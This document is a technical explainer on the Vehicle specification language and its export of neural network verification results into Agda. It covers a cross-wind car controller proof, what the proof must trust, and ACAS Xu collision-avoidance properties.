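# Vehicle and Agda: from verified neural networks to proofs about whole systems

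## A car in a cross-wind: the problem and its proof

Vehicle is a programming language and compiler for stating properties that a neural network must satisfy. It also lets users include a proof of such a property in a larger proof about the machine the network controls. A user writes the property once. The compiler sends it to a specialised network checker, then passes the result to a general-purpose proof tool, where it serves as a lemma. Engineers already use neural networks to control physical equipment, and the safety claims that matter are usually about the equipment, for example that aircraft do not collide or that a patient does not receive an overdose. Proving a property of the network's outputs is only a step towards proving such a claim.

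The proof uses two kinds of tool. A neural network verifier, such as Marabou, tries to prove that a trained network satisfies a numerical property for every input in a given range, or to find an input that violates it. In an interactive theorem prover, such as Agda, Rocq (formerly Coq) or Isabelle/HOL, a person writes definitions and proofs, and the software checks each step.

*Vehicle* (2022) aims to connect the two, so that a person can write a specification once and keep a single copy of the network in a standard file. Matthew Daggitt, Wen Kokke, Robert Atkey, Luca Arnaboldi and Ekaterina Komendantskaya wrote it while at Heriot-Watt University and the universities of Strathclyde and Edinburgh.

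The example is a car on a straight road in a gusty cross-wind. A sensor gives a noisy reading of the car's distance from the centre line, and a neural network turns the readings into steering corrections. The aim is to prove that the car never leaves the road.

A verifier such as Marabou cannot prove the safety claim alone, because it works with inequalities over the network's inputs and outputs, which don't include the road, the wind or the passage of time. Vehicle's tutorial *Exporting to Agda* makes the same point by calling the claim a temporal property of the entire system.

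Agda can easily handle the physics of this car and induction over time, but the neural network is hard to reason about in Agda. People write Agda proofs by breaking a problem into meaningful parts, and a trained network has no such parts, only weights. The network is also too big. As of 2022, recent formalisations in Coq had used networks of 10 or 20 nodes. According to the 2025 paper *Vehicle*, by Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, the largest network verified purely inside a prover had only a few hundred neurons, while specialised solvers could handle up to millions. Daggitt (2026) warns in *Formal Verification of Neural-Cyber-Physical systems* that merely writing a network down may crash the prover.

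### Cutting the proof at the network's edge

The way round this is to split the claim in two. Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice*, write the whole system as W(S(N)), where N is the network, S is the ordinary software that calls it, and W is a model of the world. Let Φ be the system property, here that the car stays on the road. Someone who understands the system then looks for a network property ψ, a statement about the network's inputs and outputs only, for which both of these hold:

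- ψ(N): the actual trained network satisfies ψ.
- ∀f. ψ(f) ⇒ Φ(W(S(f))): any function whatever that satisfies ψ, put in the network's place, gives a system that satisfies Φ.

With N substituted for f in the second statement, the two statements together imply Φ(W(S(N))). The verifier proves the first statement, and a person proves the second in Agda.

The Agda proof holds for any function f that satisfies ψ, however f is computed, so it is the same length for a network of ten nodes as for one of ten million. If the network is retrained, the proof stays the same and only the verifier has to be run again. However, someone has to find a ψ that is strong enough for the Agda proof to succeed and weak enough for a network to satisfy. The 2026 paper reports only one other known attempt to verify such systems this way, by Teuber and colleagues, who used a solver for the network and the prover KeYmaera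 X for the rest, then combined the two results with pen and paper.

Most automated work on such systems uses reachability analysis instead. The tool starts from the set of possible initial states, computes a set that contains every state the system could occupy one step later, and repeats, checking each time that the set contains no forbidden state. The advantage is that nobody has to invent ψ. Ivanov and colleagues used a tool called Verisig to show that an autonomous racing car would keep at least 30 centimetres from a wall. However, Daggitt and colleagues reported in 2022 that Verisig scaled only to networks of about 100 neurons.

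The guarantee usually covers a fixed number of steps, rarely more than a few hundred according to Daggitt and colleagues (2026), and the computation required grows quickly with the number of steps and the complexity of the system. The car is difficult for this method because the wind speed can change by up to 1 at every step and has no overall limit. After n steps it can be anywhere between −n and n, so the set of reachable states keeps growing. A proof for all time needs some quantity that stays bounded even though the wind speed can grow without limit, and in the Agda proof a person supplies that quantity.

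### The model

*The use of a formal simulator to verify a simple real time control program* (Boyer, Green and Moore, 1990) gives a machine-produced proof that a hand-written controller keeps a simulated vehicle within three units of its course in a varying cross-wind. The proof also shows that the controller brings the vehicle back to its course if the wind ever holds steady for at least four sampling intervals. The company Imandra has reworked the proof in its own prover, and its version shows how simple the original set-up was. Every quantity is a whole number, and the controller receives only the signs of the current and previous positions. In 2022, Daggitt and colleagues kept the road and the wind but used fractions instead of whole numbers, added noise to the sensor, and replaced the hand-written controller with a neural network.

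The road is 6 units wide, so a car at sideways position p is on it when |p| ≤ 3. Four numbers make up the state: the wind speed w, the position p, the car's own sideways velocity v, and the latest sensor reading s. All four start at zero. Wind speed here means the distance the wind would push a passive car in one step, so the model can add it directly to v. At each step the environment supplies a wind shift δ of at most 1 in either direction and a sensor error of at most 0.25. Writing ε for the error in the old reading and ε′ for the error in the new one, the update is:

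- w′ = w + δ
- p′ = p + v + w′
- s′ = p′ + ε′
- v′ = v + controller(s′, s)

The controller receives only the current and previous readings. It has no direct measurement of the wind or of the car's velocity.

The theorem is that the car is on the road after any finite sequence of wind shifts and sensor errors within those bounds, however long, so the guarantee has an infinite time horizon. It doesn't involve probabilities, so it covers the worst wind within the bounds as well as the typical one.

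The network property ψ that makes the proof work is this. If the current reading x and the previous reading y both lie within 3.25 of the centre line, then

|controller(x, y) + 2x − y| < 1.25.

To see where the expression comes from, suppose the sensor is perfect. Between the last two readings the car moved sideways by x − y. If the wind stays the same and the controller does nothing, the car will move by the same amount again and arrive at x + (x − y) = 2x − y. To land on the centre line instead, the controller has to add y − 2x to the velocity. So controller(x, y) + 2x − y is the amount by which the actual correction misses the ideal one, and ψ requires the miss to be less than 1.25.

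### The induction

The 2022 paper by Daggitt and colleagues includes only the lemma that the induction needs. The full Agda proof is in the project's online code, but the argument is short enough to do by hand.

Let r = p + v + w, the position the car would reach at the next step if the wind did not change. The actual next position is then p′ = r + δ. The induction hypothesis is that |r| < 2 and that the latest reading s is within 0.25 of p and within 3.25 of the centre line. This holds at the start, when everything is zero.

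1. Since p′ = r + δ, the new position satisfies |p′| < 2 + 1 = 3. The car is on the road.
2. The new reading is s′ = p′ + ε′, so |s′| < 3.25. Both readings are now inside the range that ψ covers, and therefore controller(s′, s) = e − 2s′ + s for some e with |e| < 1.25.
3. The new value of r is r′ = p′ + v′ + w′. The update for position gives v + w′ = p′ − p, so r′ = 2p′ − p + controller(s′, s).
4. Substitute step 2 into step 3, with s′ = p′ + ε′ and s = p + ε. The positions cancel, which leaves r′ = e − 2ε′ + ε.

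Hence |r′| < 1.25 + 0.5 + 0.25 = 2, the hypothesis holds again, and the induction goes through.

The cancellation in step 4 is the key to the proof. It removes the car's earlier position from r′, leaving only the controller's latest error and two sensor errors, so errors cannot accumulate over time. The wind speed can also grow without limit, because the hypothesis bounds the sum p + v + w but not v or w separately. A wind speed of 1,000 does no harm as long as the car's own velocity is close to −1,000.

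The constants in ψ come from this arithmetic. Half the road's width is 3. Subtracting 1 for the next gust and 0.75 for sensor error leaves a tolerance of 1.25 for the network. The sensor term is 0.75 because the newest error, which is at most 0.25, counts twice and the previous one once. The 3.25 is the half-width plus the largest sensor error. If the sensor's error could reach 0.5, the tolerance would fall to 0.5, and if it could reach two thirds, this proof would leave the network no tolerance.

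Imandra's version of the 1990 problem uses almost the same invariant. It lists thirteen permitted pairs of position and combined velocity (wind plus car). The sum of each pair is between −2 and 2, so one more unit of wind gives at most 3. But in Imandra's version the controller is a small piece of code that the prover can unfold and compute with. Given a deliberately flawed controller, Imandra produces a counterexample made of three gusts in the same direction. Agda cannot unfold the network or compute with it, so the proof has to rely on ψ for everything the prover could otherwise have derived from the controller's code.

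The second theorem from 1990, that the car returns to its course in a steady wind, has no counterpart in the neural version, and ψ is too weak to prove one. With a constant wind and a perfect sensor, the next position is e, and ψ allows any e with |e| < 1.25. A network could therefore satisfy ψ and still keep the car one unit to the left of the centre line forever.

### What the model leaves out

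The model divides time into discrete steps, and the theorem shows that the car is on the road at each step but does not cover its path between steps. In 2026, Daggitt and colleagues proved the same theorem in Agda, Rocq, Isabelle/HOL and Imandra. They kept the discrete model for simplicity, though they acknowledged that continuous equations would describe the car better. Their drug-dosing proof does treat a continuous system. The model also treats the car as a point, and the proof uses exact arithmetic, whereas a running network rounds. The theorem assumes that gusts and sensor errors always stay within their bounds, so it does not apply if a sensor drops out even once.

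The unbounded quantities cut both ways. Allowing any wind speed makes the theorem stronger. Allowing any car velocity, and any change of velocity in one step, makes the controller's job much easier than it would be on a real road. A short run shows by how much. Suppose the controller applies the ideal rule y − 2x exactly, and the wind and the sensor conspire against it:

| Step | Wind shift | Sensor error | Wind speed | Position | Reading | Correction | Velocity after |
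|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 1 | 1 | 1.25 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| 2 | −1 | −0.25 | 0 | −1.5 | −1.75 | 4.75 | 2.25 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.25 | 1 | 1.75 | 2 | −5.75 | −3.5 |

At step 3 the car is 1.75 from the centre line, the furthest it can get under this rule. But the last correction changes the sideways velocity by nearly the full width of the road per step. A real car's tyres limit how sharply it can steer, and a model with such a limit would need a different ψ and probably a limit on the wind as well.

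### An easy task and a large network

The same rule shows how simple the task is for a network. The formula y − 2x satisfies ψ with e = 0 everywhere, and it takes one multiplication and one subtraction. Daggitt and colleagues used a three-layer, densely connected network with over 20,000 nodes. They say in the 2022 paper that the problem is hardly challenging for a network and that the size is "complete overkill". They suggest, but did not try, adding waypoints that the car must pass through or regions that it must avoid. The theorem about staying on the road would keep its wording, but the controller would need more inputs.

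They also write that the proof improves on earlier prover-based proofs about systems with neural networks by three orders of magnitude. Its network has 20,000 nodes, a thousand times the 20 in the earlier Coq work, but the two numbers measure different things. The Coq work represented its 10 or 20 nodes inside the prover. Here the nodes stay in a file that Marabou reads, and Agda has only a name for the network, the type of its inputs and outputs, and the statement that ψ holds. The Agda half of the proof would therefore be the same for a network with 20 nodes.

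So the thousandfold gain comes mostly from the verifier, and the node count somewhat overstates even that achievement. Marabou took about 20 seconds on a mid-range laptop, but the difficulty of such a check depends less on the number of nodes than on how many of the nonlinear ones can switch between regimes over the input range. A network with two inputs that has learned something close to a straight-line rule may have few such nodes. The paper does note that every weight is distinct and non-zero, so the network is at least not a small one padded with zeros.

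The 2022 proof did change what a person can prove in Agda about a system that contains a network of this size. The network no longer had to be small enough for Agda to handle, only small enough for the verifier, whose limits were already far higher and were rising faster. The tradeoff is that the theorem about the car now depends on a result that Agda has not checked.

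## How the verifier's result enters Agda, and what must be trusted

Everything in the Agda proof about the car's network comes from a short text file, the Vehicle specification. The compiler translates this file twice, once into queries for Marabou and once into an Agda module. With some type signatures left out, the car's specification is:

```
@network
controller : Tensor Real [2] -> Tensor Real [1]

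normalise x = foreach i . (x ! i + 4) / 8

safeInput x = forall i . -3.25 <= x ! i <= 3.25

safeOutput x =
  -1.25 < controller (normalise x) ! 0 + 2 * (x ! 0) - x ! 1 < 1.25

@property
safe = forall x . safeInput x => safeOutput x
```

The `@network` line gives the network a name and a type, which says that it takes two real numbers and returns one. The user passes the trained network to the compiler separately, as an ONNX file (a standard format for networks), and the compiler checks that the sizes match. The `!` operator selects a component, so `x ! 0` is the current sensor reading and `x ! 1` the previous one. Sizes are part of the types, so an out-of-range index such as `x ! 2` fails to compile. The line under `@property` is ψ.

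The 2022 version of the example had no `normalise`. Networks learn best from inputs on a small common scale, so in 2025 Daggitt and colleagues rescaled the readings from the range −4 to 4 to the range 0 to 1. They call the original quantities, here in metres, the problem space, and the rescaled numbers the input space. The specification stays in the problem space, so someone who knows about cars but not machine learning can check it.

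### From the specification to two queries

A query is a set of inequalities over the network's inputs and outputs, and a verifier looks for numbers that satisfy all of them at once. Vehicle therefore has to turn "ψ holds for all readings" into "these inequalities have no solution", which takes four steps for the car.

1. Negate ψ. The question becomes whether there are readings p₀ and p₁, both between −3.25 and 3.25, for which controller + 2p₀ − p₁ is either at most −1.25 or at least 1.25.
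2. Split at the "or". The inequalities in a query must all hold together, so each alternative becomes a query of its own.
3. Replace the function by variables. Marabou's query language has no function called `controller`. It has variables x₀ and x₁ for the network's inputs and y₀ for its output, and the ONNX file determines how y₀ depends on the other two. The call to the network becomes y₀, with x₀ = (p₀ + 4)/8 and x₁ = (p₁ + 4)/8.
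4. Eliminate the readings. Solving for them gives p₀ = 8x₀ − 4 and p₁ = 8x₁ − 4, and Vehicle substitutes these everywhere.

The limits on the readings become (3.25 + 4)/8 = 0.90625 and (−3.25 + 4)/8 = 0.09375. The expression 2p₀ − p₁ becomes 16x₀ − 8x₁ − 4, so "at most −1.25" turns into 16x₀ − 8x₁ + y₀ ≤ 2.75 once the 4 has moved to the right. These are the numbers that Daggitt and colleagues print in 2025:

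| | Both inputs lie between | Last line of the query |
|---|---|---|
| Query 1, output too low | 0.09375 and 0.90625 | 16x₀ − 8x₁ + y₀ ≤ 2.75 |
| Query 2, output too high | 0.09375 and 0.90625 | −16x₀ + 8x₁ − y₀ ≤ −5.25 |

If neither query has a solution, the network satisfies ψ. Suppose a network gave the correction −1.3 when both readings were zero. Then x₀ = x₁ = 0.5 and y₀ = −1.3 would solve query 1, since 8 − 4 − 1.3 = 2.7. Vehicle translates such a solution back into the problem space, so the user would see two readings of zero and a correction of −1.3, rather than inputs of 0.5.

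In 2022 the compiler could not do step 4 for a rescaled input. Daggitt and colleagues reported that even the property f(v + 2) ≤ 0 produced an error, because the compiler could replace a user's variable only when it exactly equalled a network input. The 2025 compiler rearranges the equations by Gaussian elimination and handles inequalities by a similar method, Fourier–Motzkin elimination.

Marabou accepts only linear constraints, and Vehicle rejects a property that mixes "for all" with "there exists". The 2022 team started with Marabou because the last line of each query relates the output to the inputs, and solvers that push whole regions of inputs through the network could not handle such a line. According to Daggitt, Vehicle was producing queries in VNN-LIB 2.0, a shared format for verifiers, by June 2026.

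### The Agda module

Once Marabou has answered, the command `vehicle export` writes an Agda module. Its essential lines are:

```
postulate controller : InputVector → OutputVector

abstract
  safe : ∀ x → SafeInput x → SafeOutput x
  safe = checkSpecification record { cache = "path/to/cache" }
```

Agda accepts a postulate without a definition or proof. The raw network is a postulate in Agda, so Agda cannot compute with it. Because the network is raw, the Agda model of the car has to rescale its readings before passing them to the network, as the real car's software does.

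`SafeInput` and `SafeOutput` return a Boolean (true or false) in the Vehicle file, but in Agda they return types. Agda represents a proposition as a type, and proving the proposition means constructing an element of that type. The change is necessary because no Agda program can determine whether a statement about every input to an undefined function is true. But the condition of an "if" must stay Boolean, since Agda has to evaluate it. The same helper function can be used both in an "if" condition and in a proposition. In 2026 Daggitt and colleagues gave the example of a user-defined negation applied inside an "if" on one line and to a "for all" statement on another. Vehicle runs its type checker again with the kind of each Boolean left unknown, infers the kind from the surrounding code, and exports two versions of the helper.

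The `abstract` keyword hides the body of `safe`, so the rest of the proof can use its statement but cannot depend on where it came from. The body is a macro, which is code that Agda runs while checking the file. It runs `vehicle validate`, which reads the verification cache. The cache holds the queries, Marabou's result for each, and the location and hash of every network and data file used. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents, so retraining the network changes it. If the hashes still match, Agda accepts `safe` without running Marabou again. This saves time because Agda users may recheck a file several times a minute. Verification took 20 seconds for the car in 2022, which would have been a nuisance at that rate, and it can take hours or days for large networks.

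### Why the network stays outside

In most links between provers and automatic solvers, the user writes the specification inside the prover, which translates it for the solver. The 2026 paper gives several reasons for not doing that here. PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, has about 3,500 operators, while earlier attempts to represent trained networks in Rocq, Isabelle/HOL and Imandra supported three. No prover the team knew of could train a network or deploy one to custom chips. Work done inside one prover would also be useless in another. *Developing programming language support for end-to-end verification of neural AI agents* (Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, 2025) emphasises maintenance, because engineers retrain networks and a copy inside the prover would not be the one in use.

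Two of these reasons, the number of operators and the size of networks, bear most directly on whether Agda could do the final check. A team could train in PyTorch, deploy from PyTorch, and still check the finished network in Agda if Agda could represent it. The other reasons are good reasons to have a separate specification language, but they don't show that Agda must accept the verifier's result without checking it.

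The 2026 paper accepts two costs. Nobody can reason about the network's internal structure in the prover, which its authors think practical projects rarely need. And the trusted computing base grows, meaning the software whose mistakes could make a false theorem pass. How much it grows is easier to see from the 2025 paper's version of the proof, which has three parts:

- The raw network gives neither query a solution. Marabou establishes this.
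- If so, the network together with its rescaling satisfies ψ. This depends on the compiler.
- Any controller that satisfies ψ keeps the car on the road. A person proves this in Agda.

Agda checks only the last part.

### The solver and rounding

If Marabou has a bug and misses a solution, `safe` is false and nothing in Agda will reveal it. Rounding makes this a practical risk, because Vehicle's specifications treat numbers as exact while solvers compute with rounded numbers for speed. Daggitt and colleagues acknowledged in 2022 that ignoring floating-point arithmetic compromises soundness, and noted that researchers had recently found similar faults in some verifiers. They planned to add floating-point types, but in 2025 they still listed the mismatch as an open problem.

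The deployed network also rounds, at a precision that the 2025 paper puts anywhere between 4 and 32 bits. Even a perfect solver would not fix this, because it would verify the exact network, while the car runs the rounded one. The car's proof leaves no margin for rounding error, because its constants already add up to the full half-width of the road. The published proof uses a tolerance of 1.25 and includes no bound on the rounding error. An engineer could create a margin by using Marabou to verify a tolerance of 1.24 and then showing separately that rounding never moves the output by more than 0.01. For a network this simple, that is probably feasible at 32 bits but may well not be at 4.

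### The compiler

Most mistakes in ψ itself would be detected, because both translations inherit them. If ψ were too weak, the induction in Agda would fail, and if it were too strong, Marabou would probably find a counterexample. The dangerous mistakes are those that affect only one of the two translations.

An error in the text of the 2022 paper shows what such a mistake could look like. The paper's worked compilation gives the range of the readings as 3.25 ≤ p ≤ −3.25, which no number satisfies. A real query containing that line would have no solution for any network, so Marabou would report success. The Agda module would still state ψ for the correct range, and any network would appear to keep the car on the road.

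For this half of the compiler, Daggitt and colleagues had by 2025 formally defined the meaning of Vehicle's core language and of the queries, and had proved in Agda that the translation between them is sound. They did the same for the translation Vehicle uses in training, which turns a specification into a score for gradient descent to minimise. However, the compiler that people run is a Haskell program, and these proofs might not cover a mistake in the Haskell code.

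The export to provers had no such proof in 2025. The 2026 paper adds a soundness theorem with a written proof, which assumes that the type checker, the constraint solver inside it and the pass that specialises functions to concrete types are correct. The theorem covers the sorting of Booleans into values and propositions, but not the last step, in which 772 lines of Haskell turn the result into Agda text. The paper argues that the risk is low because Vehicle's language is tiny compared with a prover's logic. That seems reasonable for a specification as short as the car's, which a careful reader can compare with the exported module line by line. But some Vehicle specifications are more than 300 lines long, and such a comparison would be much less reliable for them.

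The export also turns Vehicle's real numbers into fractions, because Agda's standard library has no standard reals. According to the 2026 paper, this is sound as long as the network contains no transcendental operations such as tanh. A network built from additions, multiplications and comparisons, with fractions for weights, always maps fractions to fractions, so the postulated function can exist. With tanh, the true output is usually irrational, and the postulate would describe a function that the network does not compute. The restriction matters little for the car. Strictly, the theorem covers only gusts and sensor errors that are fractions, but the induction uses no property specific to fractions, so it works equally well for real numbers. Where real numbers matter more, a user can export to Rocq, which has them.

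### The cache and the file

Vehicle's hashes guard against the likeliest accident, in which someone retrains the network and forgets to verify it again. They leave several gaps.

In 2022 Daggitt and colleagues said that a malicious or careless user could edit the generated module and change the statement of `safe` without Vehicle detecting it. For example, changing 1.25 to 0 would make `safe` a contradiction, because no number has an absolute value below 0, and Agda could then derive any theorem from it. Vehicle stores a hash of the module, but an Agda macro cannot determine which file it is running from, so Vehicle cannot locate the file to hash again. Daggitt and colleagues hoped for a fix in Agda. The module in the 2026 paper opens with a warning not to modify it by hand.

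Agda may also skip the check. The Vehicle manual page *Exporting a specification to an ITP* explains that Agda runs the macro only when it first checks the module or when the module's text changes. If someone replaces the network during a session, Agda can keep accepting the old result. The manual links to a proposed fix in Agda. Until that fix is available, a build script can run `vehicle validate` directly before anyone relies on the theorem.

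The easiest gap to miss arises when the user exports without naming a cache, because Vehicle then turns every property into a bare postulate. The car theorem still type-checks in Agda, even if no solver has been run on the network. Agda's safe mode can't single out this case, because it rejects all postulates and every module that Vehicle generates contains one for the network itself. Someone has to open the file and check whether `safe` is defined by the macro.

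Even with the macro, the cache records Marabou's answers but contains no proof of them. The hashes apply to the ONNX file at the recorded location. If an engineer converts that file for a chip in the car, the conversion is another unverified step.

### Certificates instead of trust

A solver could return a proof along with its answer. For the car, this proof can be very short. Suppose the network had learned the ideal rule exactly, correction = p₁ − 2p₀, which in the input space is y₀ = −16x₀ + 8x₁ + 4. Adding that equation to the last line of query 1 cancels the variables and leaves 4 ≤ 2.75, which is false, so query 1 has no solution. Query 2 reduces in the same way to −4 ≤ −5.25. A checker needs only the lines to add and their multipliers, and it can compute the sum in exact fractions.

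A real network has nodes that switch between linear regimes, so the solver splits the problem into cases and gives multipliers for each one. Finding the cases and multipliers is hard, but checking them takes only simple arithmetic, though possibly a lot of it. The idea comes from proof-carrying code, in which a program comes with evidence that it is safe. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (Komendantskaya, 2025) extends the term to programs that contain neural networks.

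Parts of this already exist. The 2026 paper points to an extension of Marabou by Isac and colleagues that produces proofs, and to a checker by Desmartin and colleagues that can import those proofs. The checker was written and verified in the prover Imandra. As of August 2026, neither was connected to Vehicle. Daggitt and colleagues described the connection as future work and expected it to be seamless.

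That may be optimistic for Agda, because a checker needs the network's weights to check a certificate, and the design is meant to keep them out of Agda. It would be simpler for Imandra's checker to confirm Marabou's proof and for the cache to record that it did. Users would then have to trust Imandra and its checker instead of Marabou and its rounding, which is much better because the checker comes with its own proof. They would still have to trust the compiler, the cache and the link to the file.

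A more ambitious version defines the network inside the prover. The 2026 paper sketches this for Isabelle/HOL, where Vehicle's export already treats the network as an unknown function with assumed properties. If someone supplied the actual function and an imported proof that it has those properties, Isabelle could check everything itself. A compiler mistake could then make the proof fail but could not let a false theorem pass, and neither the cache nor a stray postulate could affect the result. Someone would still have to show that the function in Isabelle matches the ONNX file. Size is again the obstacle, because the car's network is far larger than any that a prover had handled alone by 2025.

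Another approach is to prove the verifier correct once, so that its individual answers need no certificates. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) released a program of this kind in *Artifact accompanying the paper "A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks"*. The program certifies robustness, meaning that a small change in the input cannot change the network's answer. The car's ψ instead limits how far the output may differ from a particular formula, so it would need its own verified tool.

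None of these methods deals with rounding in the deployed network unless the proof also models the arithmetic that the car's computer performs.

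## ACAS Xu: checking the networks without a proof about the flight

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It tracks a nearby aircraft, called the intruder, and advises its own aircraft whether to turn. Work on ACAS Xu started with a list of network properties and no theorem about aircraft, whereas the car's network property came from the proof about the road.

The original design stores its advice in a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, which is a lot for certified aircraft hardware. An early prototype replaces the table with 45 neural networks that need less than 3 megabytes in total. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) introduced one of the first neural network verifiers and tested it on these networks.

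Each network has 300 nodes in six hidden layers and takes five inputs: the distance to the intruder, the direction to the intruder, the intruder's heading relative to the aircraft's own, and the speeds of the two aircraft. It returns a score for each of five advisories, which are clear of conflict (no turn needed), weak left and weak right (1.5 degrees per second), and strong left and strong right (3 degrees per second). The system chooses the advisory with the lowest score. It selects which network to run based on the previous advisory and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, which takes one of nine values from 0 to 100 seconds.

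Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties for these networks. Property 3 requires that the networks never advise "clear of conflict" when an intruder is directly ahead and approaching. It held on all 42 networks they tried, and the checks took just under eight hours in total. Property 2 requires that "clear of conflict" never gets the worst score when the intruder is distant and slow. It failed on 35 of 36 networks, which the team judged acceptable because the networks are strongly biased toward repeating their previous advisory. Property 8 failed on the only network they tried. The counterexample confirmed that the network disagreed with the lookup table, and the team planned to fix the disagreement by retraining.

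### Property 3 in Vehicle

Vehicle's tutorial uses property 3 to introduce the language. As with the car, the specification uses real-world quantities and includes the rescaling, which subtracts a typical value from each input and then divides by the width of its range. For distance, it subtracts 19,791.091 and divides by 60,261. The table gives the limits before and after rescaling, along with the counterexample that Vehicle prints for one network.

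| Input | Range in property 3 | Range the network receives | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | 1,500 to 1,800 | −0.303531 to −0.298553 | 1,799.988667 |
| Direction of intruder (radians) | −0.06 to 0.06 | −0.009549 to 0.009549 | 0.056951 |
| Intruder's heading (radians) | 3.10 to 3.141592 | 0.493380 to 0.5 | 3.099997 |
| Own speed | 980 to 1,200 | 0.275 to 0.458333 | 980 |
| Intruder's speed | 960 to 1,200 | 0.3 to 0.5 | 960 |

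A heading of π is exactly head-on, so the range covers intruders within about 2.4 degrees of head-on, but only on one side. Headings run from −π to π, so an intruder veering slightly the other way has a heading near −π, which property 3 does not cover.

To check the property, Vehicle negates it and looks for an input within these ranges where "clear of conflict" has the lowest score. Its score must be below each of the other four, and these four inequalities fit in one query because they must all hold together. The car example needed two queries because its output could be too low or too high. Other ACAS Xu properties would need more. Property 6 requires "clear of conflict" to have the lowest score when the intruder is far away. It fails if any of the other four advisories has a score as low or lower, and its permitted directions form two separate ranges, so its negation splits into eight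 queries.

The tutorial runs property 3 on network 1_7, and Vehicle reports that it fails. This doesn't contradict the 2017 result, because Katz and colleagues excluded networks 1_7, 1_8 and 1_9 from this property. Network 1_7 is used when the previous advisory was "clear of conflict" and loss of vertical separation is 60 seconds away. In the counterexample, the aircraft are 1,800 feet apart and closing at about 1,940 feet per second. They would pass each other in under a second, almost a minute before they could be at the same height, so "clear of conflict" is probably the right advice.

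Strictly speaking, the printed point is not a counterexample, because its heading is 3.0999973, just below the required minimum of 3.10. Rounding probably explains this. A heading of 3.10 corresponds to a network input of 0.4933804, which rounds to 0.493380 at six decimal places. Converting that back gives exactly the printed heading. The other four values also convert to inputs with no more than six decimal places. The output doesn't show whether the rounding happened in the query or in Marabou's answer.

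The error is less than 0.0002 degrees, and anyone can test whether it matters by running the network at 3.10. A successful verification would give no such point to test. If the rounding is in the query, it also lowers the upper distance limit and leaves the last hundredth of a foot unchecked.

### Mistakes that still type-check

The Vehicle tutorial's comments give distances in metres and speeds in metres per second. Katz and colleagues use feet and feet per second, as does *ACAS Xu Collision Avoidance*, a tutorial for the verification tool NNV. In metres per second, an own speed of 980 would be nearly three times the speed of sound. The Vehicle tutorial's numbers match those Katz and colleagues used in 2017, so only the comments are wrong and Vehicle still checks the intended region.

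Vehicle's type checker catches an out-of-range index but not a wrong unit, because metres and feet are both represented as real numbers. Suppose an engineer trusts the comments and connects a sensor that reports metres. An intruder 500 metres ahead is 1,640 feet away, within property 3's range, but the network receives 500 and treats it as 500 feet. The verified property no longer covers that encounter, and neither Marabou nor Agda would report an error. The direction of the scores is just as easy to get wrong. In 2022 Daggitt and colleagues wrote that the advisory with the highest score is chosen, and a specification based on that description would also type-check.

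The rescaling of the aircraft's own speed may contain a more serious mistake. The tutorial subtracts 650 and divides by 1,200, the width of a range from 0 to 1,200. But 650 is the midpoint of the range from 100 to 1,200, which *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) gives for this input, based on the networks' training ranges. If the networks expect a divisor of 1,100, the tutorial's 980 corresponds to 952.5 and its 1,200 to about 1,154. A successful check would then not cover speeds from about 1,154 to 1,200 feet per second.

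### What a proof about the flight would need

The tutorial's ACAS Xu chapter covers only the network, and Vehicle's chapter on exporting to Agda uses the car example. The project's README, as copied on Ecosyste.ms, lists the ACAS Xu example as a complete specification, meaning a statement of what the networks should do. Neither the tutorial nor the Vehicle papers of 2022 and 2026 present an Agda proof that aircraft following these networks avoid collision. In 2017, Katz and colleagues left that question to future work.

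A proof would first need a model of flight. Bak and Tran use a simple model in which both aircraft keep a constant speed, the intruder flies straight, and the other aircraft turns at the advised rate. Even this model needs sines and cosines for the motion, and a square root and an arctangent to compute the network's inputs. These functions need real numbers, so Rocq would be a better starting point than Agda.

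The proof would also have to account for switching between networks. The car has one controller, but ACAS Xu selects each network using the previous advisory and the time to loss of vertical separation. The induction would have to include both in the state, and the specification would need a suitable property for every network that could run.

The hardest part is finding network properties strong enough to keep the aircraft apart. Property 3 is far too weak. If the aircraft are at the same height and within the ranges it covers, they meet in less than a second, and in that time a strong turn moves the aircraft sideways by only about 22 feet. Even with the most favourable starting angles, they pass within 200 feet of each other. A near mid-air collision means coming within 500 feet horizontally without vertical separation, so by the time property 3 applies, no advisory can prevent one. The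 property is a sensible test of the network, but a proof of separation would need conditions on what the networks do while the aircraft are still miles apart.

### The theorem is false for these networks

Bak and Tran tried to prove safety for the whole system, under generous assumptions: perfect sensors, and an aircraft that follows every advisory exactly and at once. They searched backwards from collisions:

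1. Divide all possible near mid-air collisions into small cells by position, heading and speed.
2. For each cell, calculate where the aircraft could have been one second earlier under the advisory then in force.
3. Keep only the states in which a network would really have issued that advisory.
4. Repeat until no states are left, or until the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, where the system is not yet active.

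Step 3 would normally need a neural network verifier. Bak and Tran avoided this by rounding the state to a grid before passing it to the network. This left a finite number of inputs, so they could run the network on each one. A proof by this method applies only to the system with rounding added, and any collision it finds has to be replayed without rounding.

The first attempt used 1,267,200 cells and usually found a collision within a minute. The replays confirmed collisions in the original system. In one, the aircraft was already moving away from the intruder's path when the system turned it back into it. In another, the advisory changed from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the collision, just as the intruder's direction jumped from −π to π. Both values mean the same direction, but they are at opposite ends of the network's input range.

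When Bak and Tran restricted the aircraft's own speed to between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second, they proved the rounded system safe in about 32 minutes. Just below that range, at 964.1 feet per second, they found a collision in the original system. Random testing would be unlikely to find cases like that one, in which the aircraft start at different heights. Simulated encounters of this kind produced an average of 0.07 collisions per 1.5 million, or about one in 21 million.

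These networks allow collisions, so they cannot satisfy any property strong enough to guarantee separation over the full operating range. All five networks used at equal height passed property 3 in 2017, but Bak and Tran found collisions at equal height too. A Vehicle proof of separation would need a narrower range of speeds or better networks.

### A proof for vertical advisories

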